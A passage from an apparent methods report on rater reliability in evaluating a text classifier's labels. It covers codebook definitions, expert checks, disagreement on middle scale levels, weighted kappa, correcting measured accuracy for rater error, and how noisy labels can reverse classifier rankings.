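Most of the evidence on remedies such as definitions and qualification tests is indirect, because these studies did not run the same task with and without them. The evidence still suggests which mistakes each remedy is likely to prevent.

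Definitions beside each label help when raters misunderstand a category name or boundary. Mao recommends writing criteria as conditions that a reader can check. For "Medicines", the firm could write "The message asks about the use or effects of a medicine, or describes a change since starting one". A rater who doesn't recognise amlodipine as a medicine would also need a note on the message itself. If the classifier wrote the note, it could repeat its own mistake.

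Definitions also have to cover the cases that cause disagreement. Imamovic and colleagues attribute some of the students' disagreement to guidelines that did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. Raters may rely on a label's name instead of its definition. Mao tested this with a language model by replacing the label names with neutral codes and keeping the definitions. The resulting labels agreed with the original ones at a kappa of 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when the model repeated the task unchanged.

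Contrasting examples address the boundaries between sibling labels more directly. The codebook could show a rash that began after a new medicine, labeled "Medicines", next to a rash with no known cause, labeled "Symptoms". Examples may not be enough when the differences are subtle, since Van Horn's workers could look at pictures of every species and still often chose the wrong one.

Qualification tests can exclude people who lack the necessary knowledge, but only if the questions require that knowledge. Schroeder and colleagues used check questions on which nearly all the workers in an earlier exercise had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of them. Suggestions greatly changed the workers' labels but did not significantly change this failure rate. Questions chosen for high agreement are usually easy, and they can't detect a mistake that most workers share. The firm should have an expert set the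 answers and should include messages like the one about amlodipine. Few people in a general crowd may then be able to pass.

**A "cannot judge" option** helps raters who recognize that they lack the knowledge to judge a message. If raters skip the 20 technical labels instead of guessing, alpha rises only from 0.38 to 0.41, but the firm learns which messages to send to an expert. The option would not have helped with the amlodipine message, because the raters thought they understood it. Instructions can also discourage raters from using the option. Imamovic and colleagues told students to choose "Uncertain" only when necessary, because choosing it would reduce the data available for training models.

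If a label-choice study asked for the parent category before the leaf label, a rater could answer "Health" and stop there. This would separate what lay raters can judge from what they can't, but it would not teach them the difference between "Symptoms" and "Medicines". It could also make ratings worse when a message fits two parents, because a rater who first chooses "Computing" can no longer choose "Loans and debt".

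Training with discussion has produced good agreement, though how much of it came from the discussion is unclear. In *An Approach to the Frugal Use of Human Annotators*, Chen and Suominen paired an expert in applied linguistics with a novice who had a finance degree. The two labelled sentences from job advertisements with 72 narrow labels grouped under broader ones, and met between rounds to discuss the labels they disagreed on most. Average kappa was 0.76, and only nine of the narrow labels fell below the threshold for tentative conclusions. Orientation and meetings took 22 of the project's 376 working hours.

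The firm had no comparison pair who worked without meetings. Two people who settle difficult cases together may also agree because they share understandings that aren't in the codebook. The firm could check for this by giving the codebook to a rater who had not attended the meetings.

**Asking raters for their own answer first** reduces the influence of the model's label. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's output only after making an initial judgement. The firm could have raters do the same for part of its sample, choosing a leaf before they see and rate the model's choice, though this would take longer than rating alone. The firm could also insert some labels that an expert knows to be wrong, preferably siblings of the correct leaf, to see how often raters accept them.

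### When to use an expert

The firm needs an expert when the correct leaf depends on facts that are in neither the message nor the codebook. More lay raters or stricter attention checks would not have corrected the label on the amlodipine message, because the raters were already careful and unanimous. Van Horn and colleagues conclude that measuring a classifier's accuracy on fine categories requires expert-checked test data, although they found that some wrong labels in the training data did little harm.

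Experts can check a sample of the messages instead of all of them, but the sample needs to include some on which the raters agreed. The expert in *WhoSaidIt* reviewed a subset focused on disagreements, which finds many errors efficiently but misses those that all the raters share. In the example where all three raters accept 20 wrong labels, they would be unanimous on about 151 of the 200 messages, including the 20 with shared errors. An expert who reviewed only the other 49 would find none of those 20. A random 30 of the unanimous messages would include about four of them on average, with only about a 1% chance of including none.

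The firm should also have a second expert label some of these messages independently. If the experts agree with each other but not with the lay raters, missing knowledge is the likely cause. If the experts disagree too, the firm should look first at the codebook and the categories.

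## Why raters disagree most about middle ratings

Middle ratings often account for most of the disagreement in a study, even when the raters understand the material. A pharmacist who can correct the raters' verdict on the amlodipine message still can't tell them what "partly right" means if the codebook doesn't define it. Part of the disagreement comes from how raters use the scale, and part from how evaluators count disagreement.

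### Specific agreement for each mark

Evaluators can calculate specific agreement, the share of a level's uses that another rater matched, for every level of a scale, not only for rejections as in *SCALE*. For two raters,

specific agreement = 2 × (items both raters placed at the level) / (both raters' total uses of the level)

In the firm's study of 100 labels, the two raters used "partly right" 28 times between them. Both chose it for five labels, which accounts for 10 of the 28 uses, so specific agreement is 10/28, or 0.36.

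| Mark | Uses | Specific agreement | Expected by chance | Alpha, this mark against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 156 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Partly right | 28 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Wrong | 16 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Specific agreement is usually higher for common marks because they match by chance more often. The last column corrects for this by calculating alpha for each mark with the other two merged. "Right" then loses its lead over "wrong", but "partly right" still has the lowest value. Only 23 labels got a "partly right" from at least one rater, so the 95% interval for the 0.36 is wide, at roughly 0.18 to 0.59. It overlaps the interval for "wrong", which is 0.35 to 0.84.

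"Partly right" was also involved in 18 of the 20 mismatches. A high share is expected on a three-level scale, because every one-step mismatch involves the middle level. Random pairing would produce a share of about 66%.

### A middle level has two boundaries

Raters can mistake a good label for a partly right one, but they are unlikely to mistake it for a wrong one. They can mistake a partly right label for either a good one or a wrong one. A simple model shows how much this affects agreement.

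Suppose every label has a true degree of fit, with 0 halfway between good and bad. Raters perceive the fit with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. They mark a label "right" if the perceived fit is above 0.5, "wrong" if it is below −0.5, and "partly right" in between.

For a label with a true fit of 0, each rater has a 68% chance of choosing "partly right" and a 16% chance of choosing each of the other marks. Two raters therefore both choose "partly right" 47% of the time and match on one of the other marks 5% of the time, so they agree on 52% of such labels. For a label with a true fit of 1.5, each rater has a 98% chance of choosing "right", so two raters agree 96% of the time.

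The table compares these cut-offs with a wider middle level and with a scale that has no middle level.

| True fit | Cut-offs at ±0.5 | Cut-offs at ±1 | One cut-off at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 73% | Over 99% |

Raters agree least about labels near a cut-off between two levels. In the first column, middling labels are hard to agree on because the middle level is narrow compared with the raters' errors, so every label in it is close to a cut-off. A wider middle level makes these labels easy to agree on, but makes fairly good and fairly bad labels harder. On a five-level scale, the second and fourth levels also have a cut-off on each side, so the model predicts low agreement there as well as in the middle.

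In this model, raters who apply different standards, as in Mao's astronomy pilot, have different cut-offs. If one rater requires a fit of 0.5 for "right" and another requires 1, they will disagree about every label whose fit falls between those values, even if neither makes random errors.

### What a middling average can hide

Evaluators often average the ratings of each item. If "wrong" is 1, "partly right" is 2 and "right" is 3, the variance of an item's ratings around their mean, m, can't exceed

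(m − 1) × (3 − m)

The ratings reach this limit when raters use only the two ends of the scale. The limit is 1 for a mean of 2, 0.36 for a mean of 2.8 and 0 for a mean of 3. Raters must therefore be close together when their average is near the top of the scale, but they can be far apart when it is in the middle. Three ratings of "partly right" average 2, and so do one "right", one "partly right" and one "wrong".

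Items that split raters between the two ends of the scale have middling averages, as do items that raters place in the middle. An evaluator who sorts items by their average rating will therefore tend to find the most disagreement in the middle, even if raters have no special difficulty with middling items.

Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, looked at the individual ratings behind mid-scale averages. They used an existing collection in which about 25 people had rated each English word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They selected the 500 nouns, out of 5,448, with averages closest to 3 and used an algorithm to sort them into three groups by how their ratings were distributed.

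| Group | Nouns | Typical ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between the ends | 170 | 26% chose 1 and 26% chose 5; 19% chose 3 | "definition" |
| Centred on the middle | 163 | 32% chose 3; 16–18% chose each other level | "discussion" |
| Spread out, leaning high | 167 | 26% chose 4; the rest were fairly even | "hour" |

For "definition", 32% of raters chose 1 and 32% chose 5. For "discussion", 48% chose 3. The averages are almost the same, but probably only "discussion" was widely seen as half-concrete. Even in the group centred on the middle, two raters with the typical distribution would choose the same level only about 22% of the time, compared with 20% if they picked levels at random.

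The algorithm would have produced three groups from any data, so the result does not show that there are exactly three kinds of disagreement. It also does not show that middling averages are meaningless. A classifier using information such as how strongly people associate a word with sight or touch could distinguish mid-scale nouns from very concrete ones 93% of the time and from very abstract ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knupleš and colleagues suggest either leaving out mid-scale words or taking account of how the raters disagreed about them. The firm could do the second by publishing how many labels received each combination of marks instead of an average score.

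### What "partly right" can mean

The cut-off model assumes that raters all judge the same quality and differ only in where they draw the line. But "partly right" may cover several different faults.

| Possible reason for "partly right" | Message | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Right parent, wrong leaf | A customer asks why a loop in a program never stops | Writing code |
| Too broad | A customer asks whether a home policy covers a burst pipe | Insurance |
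| One of two topics | A customer wants an Excel formula for car-loan payments | Spreadsheets |
| True but beside the point | A customer wants a letter to the tax office to sound more polite | Tax |

Some of these labels are worse than others. The first should have been "Fixing code" and the last "Editing". The third is defensible, and the second is the best available because the taxonomy has no narrower label for home insurance.

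Raters who interpret "partly right" differently can disagree often without being careless. Suppose they judge 10 labels of each of three kinds: labels that name the wrong leaf of the taxonomy, labels on messages with two topics, and labels that are beside the point. One rater marks the first two kinds "partly right", and another marks the last two. Each uses the mark 20 times and they match on 10 labels, so specific agreement is 0.50, even though both could repeat the exercise and give exactly the same marks.

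Librarians' verdicts on automatic subject indexing show that suggestions can be partly right in different ways. In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) had specialists mark the subjects that three systems suggested for 50 catalogue records as correct, incorrect, or technically correct but irrelevant. Two of the systems tended to suggest plausible terms that were too broad, and one of these also suggested valid terms that were irrelevant to the record. The third copied subjects from similar records. It gave a linguistics title the correct subject "German", but added "English" and "Spanish" because they appeared with "German" on another record. A lay rater might call all of these suggestions "partly right" because each is connected with the material, but the errors have different causes and a developer would fix them in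 different ways.

### Where published ratings disagree

Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) found the expected pattern in *SHOE*, while developing a way to score computer-vision systems that describe what people in pictures are doing with objects. Five annotators rated the similarity of 500 pairs of descriptions, such as "lean on couch" and "sit on couch", from 0 to 4. When the most common score for a pair was 0 or 4, most annotators had given that score, but when it was 2, the other votes spread to neighbouring scores.

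Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because votes can spread in both directions from 2 but in only one direction from 0 or 4. The annotators also used the scale differently. One gave 0 more often than the others, another gave 4 most often, and two tended to stay near the middle. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57.

The evidence from a three-level scale is less clear. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon their positions when a user challenges them with philosophical arguments. A person and GPT-4o each rated the responses as holding the position, partially capitulating or fully capitulating. They disagreed on 58 of 152 responses, and in 54 of those cases one of them had chosen partial capitulation.

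| Verdict | Specific agreement | Kappa, this verdict against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Held position | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Partial capitulation | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Full capitulation | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Specific agreement was lowest for full capitulation, the rarest verdict. After correction for chance, full and partial capitulation were about equally unreliable. The middle level was involved in 54 of the 58 mismatches, but this exaggerates its difficulty, because random pairing would have put 82% of mismatches there. The figure is better evidence that the person and GPT-4o rarely confused the two extremes.

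A scale with several middle levels can appear more reliable than a yes/no question. In *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), five expert annotators rated how well six stories kept up tension on a scale from 1 to 5, with a reported alpha of 0.93. Three of the annotators then judged, yes or no, whether 600 computer-generated endings matched how the stories really continued. Two annotators agreed only 70.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40.

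The small sample of six stories weakens the comparison, and their range from low to high tension makes a high alpha easier to reach. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.92 for the average of the five annotators, which implies about 0.70 for a single annotator. Interval alpha for individual ratings would normally be close to 0.70, so the alpha of 0.93 probably overstates how well individuals agreed. The study still shows that removing the middle level does not make a hard judgement easy. Annotators had to decide how much of the plot an ending needed to share with the original, and that boundary can be as unclear as the two boundaries on a three-level scale.

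Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, compared how language models and people scored answers to questions about Korean culture on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the largest differences away from the middle of the scale. Smaller models differed most from people on poor answers, which they scored too high. GPT-4o tended not to give high scores to good answers.

This does not contradict the findings about human raters. Son and colleagues averaged two people's scores and excluded answers on which those scores differed by more than one point, which removed many of the hardest cases. The limits of the scale also have the opposite effect when an evaluator compares a model with a fixed human score. A model that gave every answer a 3 would match the human score for middling answers and be two points off at either end. Small errors in the middle may therefore show only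 that a model avoids extreme scores.

### Whether a middle rating counts as correct

An evaluator who wants a single accuracy figure has to decide how to count the middle ratings. In the firm's study, 78% of ratings are "right" and 14% are "partly right". The share of favourable ratings is therefore 78% if only "right" counts and 92% if "partly right" counts too. Half credit would give 85%, but that assumes a partly right label is worth half as much as a right one.

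D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, report results under both rules for LLMs4Subjects, a competition in which teams built systems to suggest subjects for records in a German technical library from a list of more than 200,000. Librarians judged the suggestions for 122 records using the same three verdicts as the 2026 study. The table shows the share of each system's first five suggestions that counted as correct.

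| System | "Technically correct but irrelevant" counts as correct | It counts as incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DNB-AI-Project | 74% | 53% |
| DUTIR831 | 70% | 49% |
| RUC Team | 71% | 48% |
| Annif | 66% | 46% |
| NBF | 44% | 23% |

For every system in the table, about one suggestion in five received the middle verdict. Middle verdicts made up 28% of the favourable verdicts for the best system but nearly half for NBF, one of the weaker systems.

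The choice of rule had less effect on the official ranking, which used recall, the share of all correct subjects that a system found. Under the stricter rule, the top four systems kept their order, and the winner's average recall fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2025) explains that the organisers counted as correct the subjects already in the catalogue and every suggestion from any system that the librarians had accepted. A stricter rule therefore reduced both the total number of correct subjects and the number each system found.

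The organisers preferred the strict rule because the lenient one rewarded systems for suggesting several subjects with almost the same meaning. A librarian who only wants suggestions to choose from might prefer the lenient rule.

Rankings are not always so stable. Au and Noronha's main measure counts partial and full capitulation together. By that measure, Nemotron 3 Super capitulated least often of the eight model configurations, on 23% of questions, but it fully capitulated on 10%, the second-highest rate. DeepSeek V3.1 capitulated on 46% but fully capitulated on only 2%. These rates come from 90 questions per model, so 10% is nine responses and 2% is two. The person and GPT-4o also had their lowest specific agreement on the full capitulation verdict. The results are too uncertain to rank the models by full capitulation, but they show why a reader needs the count at every level.

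### A coefficient that can ignore the middle

Researchers often measure agreement on ordered scales with quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that, like interval alpha, squares the distance between two ratings. In *Some Paradoxical Results for the Quadratically Weighted Kappa* (2012), Matthijs Warrens proved that this coefficient can be completely insensitive to agreement on the middle level. This happens if the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses the two levels in each opposite pair equally often. On the firm's scale, that rater would have to use "right" as often as "wrong".

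Suppose two raters mark 100 labels. They both mark the same 40 "right" and the same 40 "wrong". On each of the other 20, one rater chooses "partly right" and the other chooses "right" or "wrong". These mismatches are split evenly between the two raters and between "right" and "wrong". The raters never agree that a label is "partly right". The firm then adds 100 labels that both raters mark "partly right".

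| Measure | Original 100 labels | After adding 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specific agreement for "partly right" | 0 | 0.91 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Interval alpha | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The new labels contain no disagreement, so they halve the average observed disagreement. They also halve the expected disagreement, because every new rating is exactly at the average of the scale and adds nothing to the spread. The ratio between the two stays the same, so the coefficient does too. Interval alpha behaves almost the same way when the pooled ratings are symmetrical.

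The firm's ratings are far from symmetrical, so adding 100 agreed "partly right" labels to its study would raise interval alpha from 0.65 to 0.79. But ratings of a classifier with accuracy near 50%, or of a sample balanced between good and bad labels, could come close to meeting Warrens's condition.

For evaluators who want a single figure, Warrens recommends linearly weighted kappa, which uses the distance between ratings instead of its square. In this example, that kappa rises only from 0.80 to 0.86, so specific agreement is still the clearest way to see how raters used the middle level. *SHOE* reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.59 and an alpha that also uses squared distances, but its breakdown of votes by the most common score shows more about the middle of the scale than either coefficient.

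### Designing a better scale

Before changing the scale, the firm should find out why its raters disagree. It could ask them to mark some of the same labels again a few weeks later. If raters contradict their own earlier marks about as often as they contradict each other, the labels are probably close to a boundary between ratings. If they repeat their own marks but still disagree with each other, they probably have different cut-offs or different ideas of what "partly right" means.

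The firm could also ask for a short reason with each middle rating, because the distance between two marks is not enough alone to tell whether a rater misjudged a boundary or misunderstood the message or the category. A rater who knows that amlodipine causes swelling might mark "Symptoms" "partly right" while another marks it "right". The marks are only one step apart, but one rater has missed the point of the message. Averaging more ratings would help only with random errors near a boundary.

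The easiest change is to describe every level in words, but the descriptions have to be easy to tell apart. The annotators for *SHOE* had a description for each score, but 1 ("somewhat related but clearly distinct") and 2 ("related but easily distinguishable") could describe the same pair. For the firm, "another leaf under the same parent fits better" would be a clearer definition of "partly right", because raters can check it against the list. The codebook would then need separate rules for the other cases. For example, raters could mark a label "right" if it fits any of the customer's main requests, and "wrong" if it fits only something mentioned in passing.

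Separate yes/no questions keep these distinctions in the data. The firm could ask:

- Does the message belong under the label's parent category?
- Does another leaf fit better?
- Does the message make more than one request?

It could then combine the answers with a fixed rule and change the rule later without collecting new ratings. Au and Noronha recommend a similar change to their own scale, which mixes hedging with changes of position. They suggest labelling the two separately, because a model that adds qualifications but keeps its position differs from one that reverses it.

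More questions take more time and give raters more chances to disagree. If two raters match on 82% of answers to each of three questions and their mismatches are independent, they will match on all three for only 55% of messages. Some questions will also have a low alpha because their answers are lopsided. But the firm can see which question caused the disagreement.

The firm could also let raters give two neighbouring marks, such as "right or partly right", when they can't decide. It can then compare answers using a measure of distance between sets, as it can for messages with several categories. Under the Jaccard index, "right" and "right or partly right" count as half a disagreement because they share one of two marks. Under MASI, they count as two thirds of a disagreement.

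Suppose one rater had been undecided on each of the 14 labels that split the firm's raters between "right" and "partly right", and half of these undecided ratings had originally been "right". With two-mark answers, alpha would rise from 0.46 to 0.64 under Jaccard or 0.60 under MASI. This increase would come from recording the raters' doubt and giving partial credit for it, not from better judgment. The answers would still be useful for identifying labels near the boundary. Raters might also use the option to avoid difficult decisions, so the firm should report how often they chose it.

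Removing the middle level is reasonable if the firm only needs to decide whether to keep or replace each label. In the cut-off model, this raises agreement on fairly good labels with a true fit of 0.5 from 48% to 73%, but leaves agreement on truly middling ones at about 50%. Raters would also need a rule for messages with two topics, which they could no longer mark "partly right". Before the full study, the firm should try the new scale on a small sample that includes some labels of each kind from the table of possible reasons. It should compare specific agreement and the reasons for disagreement as well as alpha.

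## What unreliable ratings do to a classifier's measured accuracy

Unreliable ratings can make a classifier look worse or better than it is, depending on what kinds of mistakes the raters make. If the mistakes are random, an evaluator can predict the distortion and partly correct for it. If raters share mistakes, or forgive one classifier's errors more readily than another's, the evaluator needs evidence beyond the ratings to detect this.

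### The accuracy ceiling in label choice

If the firm uses one lay rater's chosen leaves as its reference labels, even a perfect classifier is marked wrong whenever the rater is wrong, so its score equals the rater's own accuracy. The firm doesn't know that accuracy, but with some strong assumptions it can estimate it from the agreement between two raters.

Assume that every message has one correct leaf, that each rater chooses it with probability a, and that raters make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the other 19 leaves. Two raters match if both are right or if both make the same mistake, so

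raw agreement = a² + (1 − a)²/19

When raw agreement is 50%, a is 0.70. A classifier with accuracy c that makes mistakes in the same way matches a rater's label with probability

c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)/19

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy against one rater |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 80% | 57% |

A gap of 10 percentage points in true accuracy shrinks to about 7 in measured accuracy. The factor is 0.69, the square root of the leaf-level alpha of 0.47. Under these assumptions, the same relation holds for any number of evenly used categories.

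A classifier can score well above the ceiling only by repeating the raters' mistakes, so such a score should worry an evaluator. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a system for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates this limit for its own test data. One listener checked 197 clips, and the results implied that about 97.1% of the test labels were correct. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not limiting its score. The estimate is uncertain because three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

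Many evaluations don't provide enough information to estimate a ceiling on measured accuracy. In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) had ten language models sort 8,660 texts into a 690-category taxonomy used in online advertising, and scored them against experts' labels. The paper gives an average accuracy of 34%, although its figures for individual models range from 41% to 55%. Kamen attributes the modest scores to the difficulty of compressing varied texts into a fixed set of categories, but doesn't report how much the experts agreed with each other. The experts gave each text about four categories, and the accuracy measure divides the number of categories chosen by both the model and the experts by the number chosen by either. On this measure, two experts who each chose four categories would score 33% against each other if they had two in common, and 60% if they had three. Without knowing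 how much the experts agreed, a reader can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models' errors.

### When the ceiling calculation fails

The figure of 70% depends on the pattern of mistakes. Each row below produces the same 50% raw agreement.

| How raters make mistakes | Rater accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independently, spread evenly over 19 wrong leaves | 70% |
| Independently, but always choosing the same tempting wrong leaf for a given message | 50% |
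| Always right on 47% of messages, guessing at random on the rest | 50% |
| All choosing the same wrong leaf on 20% of messages, independent and even on the rest | 48% |

Mistakes that raters share distort measured accuracy the most. In the last row, a perfect classifier would score 48%, while one that repeated those mistakes and got everything else right would score 68%, even though its true accuracy would be only 80%.

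If each message has a single correct leaf, at least one of two raters is wrong whenever they choose different leaves. Two raters who disagree on half the messages therefore have an average accuracy of at most 75%, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. There is no lower limit, because both could be wrong on every message, including those where they agree.

### Correcting the share of accepted labels

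In label rating, the raters' mistakes have two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct labels that a rater accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong labels that a rater rejects. If the classifier's true accuracy is θ, then

share accepted = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose raters accept 80% of correct labels and reject 80% of incorrect ones, so that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. They will accept 74% of the labels from a classifier that is 90% accurate and 68% from one that is 80% accurate. This ranks the classifiers correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 6, because the true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6. Two such raters would have an alpha of only 0.17 on the first classifier's labels and 0.26 on the second's, so raters with a very low alpha can still rank classifiers correctly.

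Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first classifier this is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to evaluations judged by a language model, and the arithmetic is the same for human raters.

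Lee and colleagues also work out the direction of the error. The uncorrected share is too high when true accuracy is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above. This explains the earlier example in which a rater's mistakes cancelled out. That rater accepted 144 of 160 good labels and rejected 24 of 40 bad ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The threshold is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which was exactly the classifier's accuracy. The same rater would have underrated a better classifier and overrated a worse one.

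The firm has to estimate the raters' sensitivity and specificity, usually by having an expert check some of the labels they judged, and the error in those estimates makes the corrected figure much less precise. Suppose one lay rater judges 200 labels from the 90% classifier, and the firm estimates the rater's sensitivity and specificity from a separate random sample of 100 labels, of which the expert finds 90 correct and 10 wrong. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. The expert's 100 verdicts alone estimate the classifier's accuracy with a standard error of 3 points, so the firm would do better to ignore the lay ratings.

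The correction is more useful if the raters' error rates stay the same, because an expert can then measure them once and the firm can apply them to every later classifier. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays valid even if later classifiers are much more or less accurate than the one the expert checked, provided a rater's verdict depends only on whether the label is correct. The firm can also choose what the expert checks. For an accurate classifier, uncertainty about the raters' sensitivity matters most, so the expert should spend more time on correct labels than on wrong ones.

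*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) assumes constant error rates. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two points in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from different reviews of the same paper, were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. If it had called 10% of the pairs similar, the correction would have put the true share at about 8%. If it had called 3% similar, the corrected share would have been negative, because a model with that specificity wrongly flags 3.2% of pairs when none are similar. The paper sets negative estimates to zero.

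The correction can fail. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked conversations with automated transaction agents and reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover defects from a reported rate of zero. In the firm's study, a lay rater who clicks "right" every time causes a similar problem, because sensitivity is then 1 and specificity is 0, which makes the formula divide by zero.

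### How the order of two classifiers can reverse

Random rating mistakes don't change which of two classifiers ranks higher, but raters can reverse the ranking if they are more tolerant of one classifier's typical errors. Suppose one classifier is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate, and raters accept 80% of the correct labels from each. The 90% classifier makes obvious mistakes, such as filing a question about code under "Insurance", and raters accept only 20% of them. Its measured accuracy is therefore 74%. When the 80% classifier is wrong, it usually picks a plausible sibling of the correct label. If raters accept more than half of its wrong labels, it scores higher than the 90% classifier.

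| Share of the second classifier's wrong labels that raters accept | First classifier (90% accurate) | Second classifier (80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 68% |
| 50% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |

In the last row, the worse classifier leads by 6 points. If the firm applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the error rates it measured on the first classifier, it would estimate the second classifier's accuracy at 100% and widen the false lead to 10 points.

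Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two language models judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave results too imprecise to be useful. Only a different method ranked the models correctly, though it overstated Gemma's lead. It starts from each model's score on a set of answers with known verdicts and uses the judge to refine that score. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's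 error rates for each model before applying a shared correction.

Errors in reference labels can change which of two classifiers appears more accurate. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) analyse two classifiers that choose between two categories. Items on which both give the same answer can't affect the comparison, so the measured gap depends on how accurate the labels are where the classifiers differ. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 15% of items, and only the worse one on 5%. If the labels are right 80% of the time in both groups, the true gap of 10 points is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and shrinks to 6 points. But suppose the raters make many of the same mistakes as the worse classifier, so that their labels are right on only 60% of the first group and on 90% of the second. The same formula then gives factors of 0.2 and 0.8, so the measured gap is 0.2 × 15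 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 point, and the worse classifier scores higher.

In an extreme case, unreliable reference labels can reverse the ranking of classifiers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider reference labels from a weak two-category classifier and a set of better classifiers that are right wherever the weak one is right. Each additional correct answer from a better classifier falls on an item whose reference label is wrong and counts as a mistake, so the best classifier gets the lowest score.

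Even if a rater's verdicts match an expert's on 95% of labels, the measured accuracy can be 5 points too high for one classifier and 5 points too low for another. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 10 points would then reliably show which classifier is more accurate. The gaps between leading systems are often much smaller.

Noisy labels are therefore most likely to mislead when classifiers have similar scores. *The Effects of Noisy Labels on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compared scores based on an existing set of noisy music tags with those based on the researchers' own annotation. The two correlated at 0.905 and 0.833 in two sets of results, but at 0.543 in a third, where the scores were closer together. Philippov and colleagues, who corrected existing word-sense labels, argue that label errors now determine how leading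 models rank on word-sense labeling.

### Why correlations shrink

The firm may also want to know whether customers are more satisfied when the model labels their messages well. Random rating errors make this relationship look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation.

To see why, treat each rating as the true quality of the label plus a random error. Here reliability means the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true differences between labels, which interval alpha estimates for a single rater. The errors have no connection with satisfaction, so they leave the covariance between ratings and satisfaction unchanged. But they increase the spread of the ratings, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. The result is

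observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the true correlation is 0.50 and a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the firm will observe a correlation of about 0.27. If the satisfaction scores are noisy too, the firm has to multiply that by the square root of their reliability. The loss is small for reliable measures, such as status scores derived from occupation codes, whose reliability of 0.82 to 0.90 would lower a correlation by less than a tenth.

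Dividing the observed correlation by √reliability reverses the effect but also magnifies the sampling error. With 200 messages, the 95% interval around 0.27 runs from about 0.14 to 0.40. After correction it runs from 0.26 to 0.73, even if the firm knows the reliability exactly. The correction also does not remove rating errors that are related to satisfaction. If raters are more lenient towards labels on cheerful messages, and cheerful customers report more satisfaction, the ratings will correlate with satisfaction however good or bad the labels are.

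### What more raters add

Averaging several ratings of each label cancels out some of the random error. With a reliability of 0.30, true differences account for 30% of the variance in one rater's marks and errors for 70%. Averaging five raters leaves the 30% intact and divides the error variance by five, to 14% of the original total. The reliability of the average is 0.30/0.44, or 0.68. The general rule for k raters is the Spearman–Brown formula:

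reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater.

| Raters per label | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Each additional rater improves reliability by less, and reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters. A paper that reports a reliability of 0.81 should also report whether the figure is for one rater or for an average of several, since an average can reach 0.81 even when the individual ratings are very inconsistent.

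For yes/no questions, evaluators more often take a majority vote. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A single such rater would accept 66% of labels from the 90% classifier and 62% from the 80% classifier. The majority would accept 77% and 70%, which are closer to the true accuracies and further apart.

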